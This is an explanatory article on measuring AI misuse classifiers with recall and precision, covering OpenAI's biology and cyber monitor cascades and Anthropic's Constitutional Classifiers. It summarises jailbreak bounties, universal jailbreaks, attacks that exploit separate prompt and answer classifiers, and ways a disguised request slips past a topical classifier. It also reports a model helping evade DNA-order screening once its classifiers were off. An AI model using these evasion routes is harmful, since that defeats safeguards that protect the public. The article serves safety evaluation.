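# Evaluating classifier-based safeguards against AI misuse using recall and precision

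## What misuse classifiers do and how recall and precision are defined

A misuse classifier is an automated system that assesses whether a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation involves help that an AI company forbids, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. It runs alongside the AI model that answers the user, called the protected model, and can block an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI added such classifiers to its ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, after deciding, as a precaution, to treat the model as capable of helping a novice cause severe biological harm.

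A classifier can err by letting harmful material through or by blocking harmless material, so testers report two main numbers. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful. Both measure only the classifier, which is one of several protections around a model.

### The path of a dangerous request

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run programs, for detailed help with making a virus more dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, describes three layers of safeguards that may stop this user.

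The first safeguard is the protected model itself, which OpenAI trained to refuse every request for help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, those useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Much of virology is dual-use because the same laboratory method can help make a vaccine or a weapon. If the training works, the user gets a refusal or a textbook-level answer. But the user may know a jailbreak, a way of wording the request that gets around the training, and then the model starts to produce the forbidden answer.

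OpenAI's misuse classifier scans all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower language model, which checks whether the answer falls into a forbidden category and, if so, blocks it.

The last layer acts on the account, usually after the conversation. Automated systems and human reviewers look for people who are trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans these users and may report extreme cases to law enforcement. Acting this late is still useful because OpenAI expects that an attacker would need to keep asking for weeks or months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a much more capable model, uses the same reasoning. It treats a single answer that slips past one layer as less of a concern because an attacker would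 probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

### Why testers score each layer separately

A test of the whole system most directly measures whether dangerous help reaches an attacker, which is what matters to the public. But a good result may come from one layer while another has failed without the test revealing it.

Shortly before GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, the independent biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions of the model, some with the biology classifiers switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One benchmark asked for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. With the full production safeguards on, the system refused 100% of these requests. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1%, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them on their own. Sometimes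 the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion, which could still teach an attacker a method that works on dangerous sequences. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A tester who saw only the production system would have recorded a perfect score both before and after the update. SecureBio noted that the fault still mattered because a jailbreak can bypass the classifiers and a company may switch them off for vetted customers.

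Evaluators can also credit the wrong layer for an improvement. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) put filters before and after a small open model, then retrained the model to prefer refusals. On a set of 60 prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 30% to 10%, while the input filter blocked 30% of prompts both before and after the retraining. The improvement came from the model, but the overall success rate alone would not show this. Meng and Zhang therefore report one failure rate for the input filter and another for the whole pipeline.

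Scoring the classifier separately is also practical, because engineers can change it without retraining the protected model. They can move its threshold (the score above which it flags a case) or rewrite the policy it applies. When someone finds a new jailbreak in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's options include patching the automated systems, updating the policy and retraining the model. A score for the classifier alone shows what a change to the classifier did. The separation is not complete, however, because for GPT-6 Astra OpenAI also uses classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, and it has to train and tune these again for each model.

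Readers who see separate scores may also multiply them together, which is a mistake unless the layers fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic behind layered defences: if one layer misses a share *m*₁ of attacks, a second misses *m*₂, and the two fail independently, then a share *m*₁ × *m*₂ gets past both. Two such layers that each miss one attack in ten would let through one in a hundred. If both layers miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

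Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often this happens, using checks on the actions of AI agents instead of biology conversations. The test had 560 actions that a safeguard ought to block, such as deleting a production database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. A set of fixed text-matching rules alone missed slightly more than either judge, 13.4%, but adding it to one of the judges helped more than adding the second judge. The joint miss rate fell to 1.3%, close to what independence predicts, because the rules and the judge shared fewer misses.

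Improving the rule set on its own did not always improve the combination. Yang added rules that cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. The study's exact rates should not be applied to biology classifiers, because it included no attacker who adapted to the defences, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The study also could not determine how much the judges failed together because they work alike and how much because some cases are hard for any judge.

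OpenAI addresses the first of these causes by training GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training may keep the layers from sharing blind spots, but it probably helps less with requests that any reader would find ambiguous.

### Tests of the protected model alone

Companies also publish scores for the model's trained refusals, measured without the classifiers. These are easy to confuse with classifier scores, because both are numbers between 0 and 1 measured on dangerous-looking prompts.

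OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent on two sets of prompts. The first came from red-teamers, people who deliberately try to defeat the safeguards, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety. The second was a heavily filtered set of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real user traffic. The model gave a safe answer to 87.9% of the first set and 96.9% of the second. A safe answer could be a refusal or a reply too general to act on. OpenAI says it relies on its other safeguards for the remaining 12.1% and 3.1%.

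In September 2026, OpenAI split the test by severity for GPT-6 Astra. The model answered safely in 99.8% of severe biology cases and 97.0% of dual-use cases, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked for excessive caution. Astra avoided refusing 97.8% of benign requests, slightly worse than its predecessor's 98.9%.

Such figures depend heavily on the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 on severe biology with a mixture of prompts that included real traffic. OpenAI also tested it on a fixed collection of jailbreaks, selected for their strength, that attacker models had written specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. It refused 10.3% of the severe biology prompts in that collection, while Astra refused 98.2%.

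These results don't measure how well the classifiers work. The classifiers around ChatGPT Agent might have caught all of the 12.1% that the model got wrong, or hardly any. If the jailbreaks that worked on the model also tended to work on the classifiers, a high average score for the classifiers would overstate how well they catch these cases.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Before scoring a classifier, a tester has to decide what counts as one case, such as a prompt or an answer. When a model refuses a dangerous prompt, the prompt is harmful but the answer is not. A classifier that reads answers should therefore let the refusal through, and marking this as a miss would grade it on the wrong task. The tester also needs a label for each case, harmful or harmless, from a source other than the classifier, usually experts applying the company's policy.

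Each case then has one of four outcomes. "Positive" here means harmful, the convention that Meng and Zhang also use, so a positive is bad news:

- A true positive (TP) is a harmful case that the classifier flags.
- A false negative (FN) is a harmful case that it misses.
- A false positive (FP) is a harmless case that it flags by mistake.
- A true negative (TN) is a harmless case that it leaves alone.

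Take an invented test of 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are truly harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (TP) | 20 (FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 120 (FP) | 9,780 (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all cases | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
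| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 120 / 9,900 = 1.2% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 9,860 / 10,000 = 98.6% |

Recall uses only the harmful row of the first table, and the miss rate that Yang measured is one minus recall. The false positive rate uses only the harmless row. Precision uses the "flagged" column, which includes both harmful and harmless conversations. The same 120 mistakes can therefore sound trivial or serious, since they are 1.2% of the harmless conversations but 60% of all flagged conversations. Because precision draws on both rows, it also changes with the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful, even when the classifier stays the same.

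Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, is the most familiar measure and the least useful here. The classifier in the example scores 98.6%. A classifier that never flags anything would score 99%, because 9,900 of the 10,000 conversations are harmless, but it would catch no attackers. The problem also arises in real tests. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on predicting whether an AI agent's actions would lead to a safety violation. When most records were harmless, a model could keep fairly high accuracy while missing a substantial share of the risky cases.

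F1 avoids this problem because it doesn't count true negatives. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A classifier that flagged all 10,000 conversations would have perfect recall but 1% precision, and its F1 would be about 0.02. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it doesn't account for how much a missed attack matters compared with a false alarm.

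Meng and Zhang's filters show the difficulty on a small scale. They tested three keyword lists of increasing strictness on 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts. By their published rates, the loosest list caught 13 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1 harmless one. The middle list caught 18 and wrongly flagged 2, which gives a recall of 0.60, a precision of 0.90 and the best F1 of the three, 0.72. The strictest list caught 22 and wrongly flagged 13, which is 4 more catches and 11 more false alarms than the middle list. Someone who feared missing a weapons request far more than flagging a biologist's harmless question could reasonably choose the strictest list despite its lower F1.

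A test this small gives only a rough estimate of recall. With 18 of 30 harmful prompts caught, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%. Half of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than one would expect among ordinary users, so precision would be lower than 0.90 on real traffic.

### Who bears the cost of each error

A false negative lets dangerous help reach the person who asked for it. If that person is an attacker, most of the harm falls on people who never used the product and had no say in where the company set its threshold. Recall counts every false negative equally, although the harm varies enormously. One missed answer about a routine laboratory step may change nothing, while another may solve the problem that was holding an attacker back.

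False positives mostly hurt legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher who is refused an answer or a security engineer who cannot test a patch. The harm depends on what a flag triggers. With some of GPT-6 Astra's classifiers, a flag only pauses the answer while a second system checks it, so a mistake causes a short delay and uses some computing. A mistaken block denies the user the answer, and mistaken action against an account can cut off their access to the service. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and accepts that it may catch valuable defensive work.

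OpenAI chose to tune ChatGPT Agent's classifiers for high recall at the expense of precision, and warned that they would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product".

Some blocked requests from honest users don't count as false positives, because testers judge a flag against the company's policy, and the policy may forbid a kind of help no matter who asks. OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology explicitly includes work that could serve vaccines and medicines. If a vaccine researcher asks for such help and the classifier blocks it, the test records a true positive, and precision goes up. Such policies can block a lot of legitimate work in cybersecurity, where defenders often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real and decide which flaws to fix first. On a set of such tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% under its ordinary restrictions and 92%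 under Daybreak Blue, a looser setting for vetted defenders.

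## Two-stage monitors for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI arranges its misuse classifiers in a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. In ChatGPT Agent's biology monitor, the first stage is a topical classifier and the second is a reasoning monitor. OpenAI still used this basic design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but had extended it to chemistry and cybersecurity and added classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity.

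### What counts as forbidden help

To define the forbidden help that a biology classifier should detect, OpenAI first worked out who might attempt a biological attack, what they would have to do and where an AI model could help them. It worked with outside experts to trace how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and collected dozens of techniques. It then picked out the critical steps, which are those that several kinds of attacker would have to complete, where failure would seriously delay or deter them, and where AI could make a central difference.

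OpenAI turned this analysis into a taxonomy with three main categories. The category determines what a user may see:

| Category | What it covers | Ordinary users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks on DNA orders | Blocked | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, growth, stabilisation or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent | Blocked | Allowed |
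| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to run experiments or obtain materials | Allowed | Allowed |

The line between high-risk and low-risk dual use depends mostly on how much practical help an answer gives and less on its subject. An explanation of how a virus enters a cell and advice on fixing a failed experiment with the same virus may share most of their vocabulary. A keyword filter would be unreliable at telling them apart, which is a good reason to use a language model instead.

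The reasoning monitor outputs a category rather than just a yes or no. This lets OpenAI use the same classifier but apply different rules to different users. Under its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users looser restrictions for legitimate work, a biodefence laboratory can get detailed dual-use answers, but weaponization stays blocked.

OpenAI also used the taxonomy to train the protected model's refusals and to find accounts for human review. This keeps the layers consistent, but a dangerous kind of help missing from the taxonomy could get past all of them. OpenAI lists incomplete policy coverage among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. A recall score would probably not reveal such a gap, because testers who label cases by the same policy would mark the missing kind of help as harmless.

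### From a message to a block

The cascade runs on each user message, tool call and final answer. Checking the tool calls matters because an agent can do harmful work, such as running a program, before it writes any answer.

Most people use ChatGPT for subjects other than biology, so the topical classifier passes only a small part of the traffic to the compute-intensive reasoning monitor. The monitor assigns the response to a category in the taxonomy, and that category determines whether the user may see it.

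A harmful answer gets through if either stage misses it, whereas with separate layers of protection, every layer would have to miss it. If someone disguises a biology question well enough that the topical classifier doesn't classify it as biology, it never reaches the reasoning monitor. The cascade's recall on harmful content therefore can't be higher than the topical classifier's recall on that content. It makes sense to set the topical classifier's threshold low, since its false alarms mainly add computation.

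The timing of the check also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the company's first model with these biology safeguards that outside developers could build into their own products. When OpenAI detects malicious use by one of a developer's users, it may hold back answers to that user until the monitor has cleared them. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the model is still writing and interrupt the answer if something harmful appears. Interrupting avoids a delay for honest users, but a malicious user may already have received part of a harmful answer. Recall counts a harmful answer as caught if the monitor flags it, whether or not the user has already received part of it.

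### How a classifier can read a policy

OpenAI hasn't released its reasoning monitor, but since GPT-5.5 it has described the monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models of different sizes that it released in October 2025.

To build a conventional classifier, developers collect thousands of messages, label each one harmful or harmless, and train the classifier to reproduce the labels. The written policy guides the labellers but is not given to the classifier.

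gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy every time it judges something. The developer supplies two texts, the policy and the content to check. The model then reasons in writing about how the policy applies and gives a verdict. For example, a policy might allow general explanations of how viruses spread but forbid troubleshooting advice for experiments on a list of dangerous viruses. Given an answer about a failed experiment, the model would consider whether the virus is on the list and whether the answer amounts to troubleshooting, and then choose a label.

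This makes the rules much easier to change. If the developer adds a virus to the list, the model can take it into account in its next verdict, whereas a conventional classifier would usually need new labels and more training. Staff can also read the model's reasoning when they investigate a mistake, although it is not proof of how the model reached its verdict.

The reasoning model has to produce a chain of reasoning for each case, which takes more time and computing than running a small classifier. A conventional classifier trained on many good labels can also be more accurate at its one task. OpenAI's cascade uses a fast classifier to check whether a text concerns biology, because that question comes up constantly and rarely changes. It uses the reasoning model to apply the policy on dual-use help, which is complicated and which OpenAI revises often.

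OpenAI calls its production monitor "specially trained", so test results for gpt-oss-safeguard don't show how well that monitor works. The two do seem to share the basic method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards for GPT-5.6, its testers could see the exact wording of the policy and the monitor's reasoning.

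### Extending the monitor to cybersecurity

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, sets two main levels of concern, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, as with ChatGPT Agent in biology.

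According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its coding tool, when classifiers flagged GPT-5.3-Codex traffic as high-risk, the system sent it to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. A programmer flagged by mistake would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described a cybersecurity monitor with the same two stages as in biology and a separate taxonomy of cyber threats. OpenAI also extended the monitor's restrictions on users outside the trusted access programme to cover large-scale searches for software flaws by AI agents and the development of attacks that chain several flaws together. It acknowledged that both activities could help defenders a great deal.

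OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, and described a single monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's examples of restricted laboratory help include troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process.

### Activation classifiers that pause an answer

GPT-5.6 also introduced activation classifiers, which look for patterns in the model's activations that tend to accompany harmful content. Activations are numbers that a language model computes as it writes, and they represent what it is processing. The topical classifiers in earlier releases judged only the content of the conversation.

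OpenAI uses activation classifiers in two ways. Some act as topical classifiers at the start of the cascade, alongside an updated version of the older topical classifiers. If any of these classifiers flags content, that content goes to the reasoning monitor. This should raise the first stage's recall, because a disguised request has to get past both the old and the new classifiers to avoid review, but it should also send more harmless content to the reasoning monitor.

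Other activation classifiers look for signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. When one finds them, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content. The system blocks the answer if the check confirms that the content is harmful, and resumes it otherwise. OpenAI uses this arrangement only for what it calls higher-risk use cases.

The pause addresses part of the timing problem. A monitor that reads finished text can react only after the model has written something harmful, whereas an activation classifier may react slightly earlier. A mistaken pause also does little harm, so the trigger can be sensitive.

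OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Sol and Terra have them, but Luna, the smallest model in the family, does not. OpenAI kept the system for GPT-6 Astra and added a separate monitor for misalignment, which looks for cases where the model itself acts outside its instructions. Misuse recall does not measure that monitor's performance.

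### What the published scores measure

OpenAI has published recall for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.6, but precision only for ChatGPT Agent:

| System and task | Test cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, topical classifier: biology or not | Resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| ChatGPT Agent, reasoning monitor: forbidden help or other biology | Past misses and borderline cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
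| GPT-5.6, whole cascade, biology | Difficult real, investigated and synthetic cases | 94.8% | None given |
| GPT-5.6, whole cascade, cybersecurity | Difficult real, investigated and synthetic cases | 80.6% | None given |
| GPT-5.6 safeguards, biology tasks for the Critical level | Key prompts from red-teamers | 93.5% | None given |

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent's topical classifier on prompts and answers chosen to represent real user traffic. Each case was labeled "biological" or "non-biological". OpenAI describes these labels as synthetic, which probably means that a model assigned them. OpenAI then chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology content, and the final recall was 96.0%. About a quarter of what the classifier flagged was not about biology. Its F1 was 0.834.

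The test measures whether the classifier recognises a request's subject, regardless of whether the request is harmful. A student's question about photosynthesis counts as a correct catch, and the 4% that the classifier missed may have been mostly harmless. Dangerous requests could be easier to recognise than average, because they tend to be specific and technical, or harder, if the attacker hides the subject. The test doesn't show which, so its 96.0% recall is not an estimate of the share of dangerous content that reaches the second stage.

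**ChatGPT Agent's reasoning monitor.** OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and cases near the line between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every case by hand and checked their labels against one another. The monitor caught 83.8% of the forbidden content (recall), and 64.7% of its flags were correct (precision), for an F1 of 0.730.

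OpenAI selected the jailbreaks in the first group because the earlier version of the monitor had missed them. The new monitor's score therefore shows that OpenAI fixed some known failures, but it is much weaker evidence of how the monitor handles jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. The borderline cases probably lower both scores, because even experts may find them hard to label. The same monitor would probably have done better on a set that also contained many obvious weapons requests and obviously harmless questions.

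Multiplying the two recall figures to get about 80% for the whole cascade would also be wrong. The calculation needs the topical classifier's recall on the same forbidden content used to test the reasoning monitor, but OpenAI measured it on ordinary biology content.

A year later, OpenAI reported how often the complete monitor around GPT-5.6, from the first classifier to the final verdict, caught harmful cases. The test set combined three kinds of cases: borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases that the team investigating misuse wanted to be sure the monitor would recognise, and cases that OpenAI wrote or generated to cover harmful behaviour it had not seen in real use. OpenAI employees and experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the cases.

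OpenAI also gave separate results for prompts and for generations, the text that the model produces:

| Domain | Prompts | Generations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Recall is higher on generations than on prompts in both domains. This is expected because the taxonomy is based on how much help an answer gives, and a short prompt may not reveal how detailed the answer will be.

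OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but the figure can't be an average of the other two, since it is higher than both. It is probably the share of cases in which the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, and if all three figures come from the same cases, scanning prompts as well as answers helps much more in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, scanning only the answers would miss 10.3% of cases, and adding the prompts would cut this to 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the miss rate would fall only from 20.2% to 19.4%.

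Yang found the same problem of shared misses among language-model judges. If the two cyber scans had failed independently, together they would have missed only about 5% of cases.

OpenAI has not judged any of its models to have reached the Critical level in biology, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. To prepare for that level, OpenAI wrote four scenarios involving novel threats and shared them with selected outside groups. It developed six tasks from these scenarios to stand in for the dangerous work, and red-teamers tried to complete them. GPT-5.6's safeguards had a recall of 93.5% on what OpenAI calls "key prompts" from these attempts.

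OpenAI calls this an early result and plans to add more scenarios, tasks and prompts. It credits the result to its "safeguards" and describes the tasks as a test of its whole "defense stack", so the figure may include cases that the protected model refused without help from the monitor. If so, it would be a different measure from the 94.8%.

### The missing precision figures

The GPT-5.6 recall figures are hard to judge without the matching precision, because a monitor can reach high recall by flagging almost everything. The figures would be much more informative if OpenAI had also published the false positive rate on difficult but harmless cases, such as a hospital laboratory's question about a dangerous virus.

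OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. A more accurate monitor could produce this increase, but so could a lower threshold or a stricter policy, either of which would also block more legitimate work. OpenAI expected some legitimate work to be blocked and let users retry a prompt on a less capable model.

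The problem continued with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour. The safeguards could slow, pause or stop tasks, including long-running ones and some unrelated to cybersecurity. The warning confirms that false positives happen but does not give their rate.

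### Why recall may be lower in cybersecurity

GPT-5.6's monitor caught 94.8% of harmful biology cases but only 80.6% of harmful cyber cases. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, though its descriptions of cyber work suggest several possible reasons.

In cybersecurity, attack and defence often involve the same work. OpenAI calls cyber activities "fundamentally dual-use", citing testing a network by breaking into it, analysing malicious software and searching for vulnerabilities. Outside advisers told the company that much vulnerability research should remain available if it involves the user's own software, open-source software or a lab set up for the purpose. But a conversation may contain no reliable evidence of who owns the target. A defender and an attacker can paste in the same code and ask the same question, and the attacker can lie about having permission. This problem doesn't really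 arise for the weaponization category in biology, because that category covers help that hardly anyone needs for honest work.

Cyber work also tends to be agentic, meaning the model carries out a long series of actions with tools. OpenAI says that meaningful help with an attack takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns". Its policy allows people to use the model to look for flaws in code, but forbids long autonomous searches and chained attacks against other people's live systems. To tell these apart, a monitor may need information about how long the agent has been working, how much it does on its own, and its aim. One command out of several hundred may show none of this. The small gain from scanning both prompts and answers fits this explanation, since both may lack this context.

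The gap could also partly reflect a choice to accept more misses in cybersecurity to avoid obstructing defenders. At the GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI argued that broad access to dual-use cyber capabilities did more good than harm because the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. But OpenAI also described its GPT-5.6 cyber safeguards as conservative, which makes a deliberately high threshold less likely.

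Alternatively, the cybersecurity test may have been harder. OpenAI built both test sets from difficult cases, and if its investigators had found subtler misuse in cybersecurity than in biology, recall would be lower in cybersecurity even for an equally good monitor. The two scores are therefore weak evidence that cyber misuse is harder to detect in general, although the nature of cybersecurity work makes this plausible.

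### Why the scores don't form a trend

OpenAI's biology monitor scored 83.8% in July 2025 and 94.8% in July 2026, but a large part of the difference could come from changes in the test cases and in what was measured. The first figure covers only the reasoning monitor, while the second covers the whole cascade and probably counts a case as caught if either the prompt or the answer triggers a flag.

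OpenAI also changed what counts as harmful. Its 2025 definition of high-risk dual use covered self-replicating agents, such as viruses. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 also cover work with toxins, which do not replicate. In cybersecurity, OpenAI restricted more kinds of help when it released GPT-5.5. After such a change, the correct label for a conversation can switch from harmless to harmful, and a monitor's recall can rise or fall without any change in its ability to tell conversations apart.

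OpenAI may also have changed the thresholds. Making the monitor flag more readily would have raised recall and probably lowered precision, but only the ChatGPT Agent results include both measures, so readers can't check. OpenAI also doesn't say how many cases any of these tests contained, so readers can't calculate how much of a difference might be due to chance.

The GPT-5.6 scores may not apply to every GPT-5.6 model. Luna lacks the activation classifiers that help screen content for Sol and Terra, but OpenAI published a single set of scores for the family and doesn't say which configuration it tested.

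The closest thing to a direct comparison suggests little change. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in tests on stored cases. It gives the same assessment for GPT-6 Astra and describes the test set in the same way. The reasoning monitor is only one stage, so these results don't rule out gains from the new activation classifiers.

External results show how much the choice of test matters. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with BioTIER, a set of biology requests that it had divided into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. According to OpenAI's Astra system card, the safeguarded version of Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that a model should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%. Sol's rate is far below the 94.8% that OpenAI measured on its own cases for the monitor around the GPT-5.6 models, even though BioTIER counts classifier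 blocks and evasive answers as refusals.

OpenAI's figure could still be right despite the gap, because SecureBio decided for itself which requests deserved a refusal, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of them. SecureBio also noted that Sol's answers varied in risk. BioTIER allows a fairer comparison between models, because both faced the same kind of test and SecureBio also measured how often they answered benign requests. Astra refused more of the requests that it should refuse, but it answered 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99% for Sol. Some of the extra safety came with extra false alarms, and because the test covers the whole system, it can't show how much of either came from the monitor.

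## Classifiers trained from written rules, and probes that read a model's activations

OpenAI's reasoning monitor receives the written policy every time it judges an answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its written rules earlier, to generate training examples for a classifier. It calls these rules a constitution and the resulting systems Constitutional Classifiers. The latest published version adds a probe that, like OpenAI's activation classifiers, reads the protected model's activations. Google DeepMind has built similar probes for its Gemini models.

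### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original method. Anthropic first lists in writing the classes of content it allows and forbids. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then helps generate many prompts and answers for each class, harmless or harmful. To add variety, Anthropic translates these texts and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains the classifiers on the results, together with a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor, which help reduce false alarms.

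This method avoids collecting and labeling thousands of real conversations about weapons, which are rare. Like other conventional classifiers, the resulting classifier takes less compute to run than a reasoning monitor but needs retraining when the rules change. The main risk is that the synthetic texts may differ from what attackers and honest scientists write.

The first system used an input classifier to judge the user's prompt and an output classifier to score the answer as the protected model produced it. If the score rose too high, the system stopped the answer at that point.

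### Tests of the first generation

Anthropic began with a prototype and paid outsiders to attack it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined for this contest as one method that drew detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical.

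Anthropic then built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary Claude users, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

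The prototype resisted thousands of hours of human red-teaming but refused too many requests. The improved version had a low refusal rate, but it was tested with automated attacks.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers, answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people got past at least one question, and it estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

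Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. A real attacker, however, could keep trying for much longer than a week.

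### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic's researchers later found jailbreaks that exploited the separation between the two classifiers. The prompt and the answer could each look harmless alone but together amount to dangerous help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes these weaknesses and the system Anthropic built in response.

Jailbreaks of this kind often make the protected model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker would therefore get less reliable help, but the difference between the two suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

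The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It evaluates the prompt first and then, as the answer appears, each new batch of text in the context of the whole conversation. They didn't need to train it specially because the existing input classifier worked well in this role.

To compare the old and new designs fairly, they set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They then paid red-teamers to attack both systems using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got useful answers to more than five of the eight. An answer was useful if language models gave it at least half the score for detail that they gave an unguarded model's answer.

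Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, so the rate per query fell by about half. Four of the attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to develop.

The improvement required 50% more computing, because a larger language model now had to read the answers as well as the prompts.

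### A cascade to reduce the cost

Anthropic next added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, which decides whether to refuse. This is the same arrangement as OpenAI's cascade, except that Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak rather than a sensitive subject.

The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore uses about as much compute as 33 runs of the large classifier, and the second stage adds 10 more runs, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used alone.

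Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the paid participants found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but the bounty result alone makes the system look stronger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

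### How an activation probe works

Most of the remaining compute went to screening everything with a separate language model. An activation probe avoids this by using activations the protected model has already produced.
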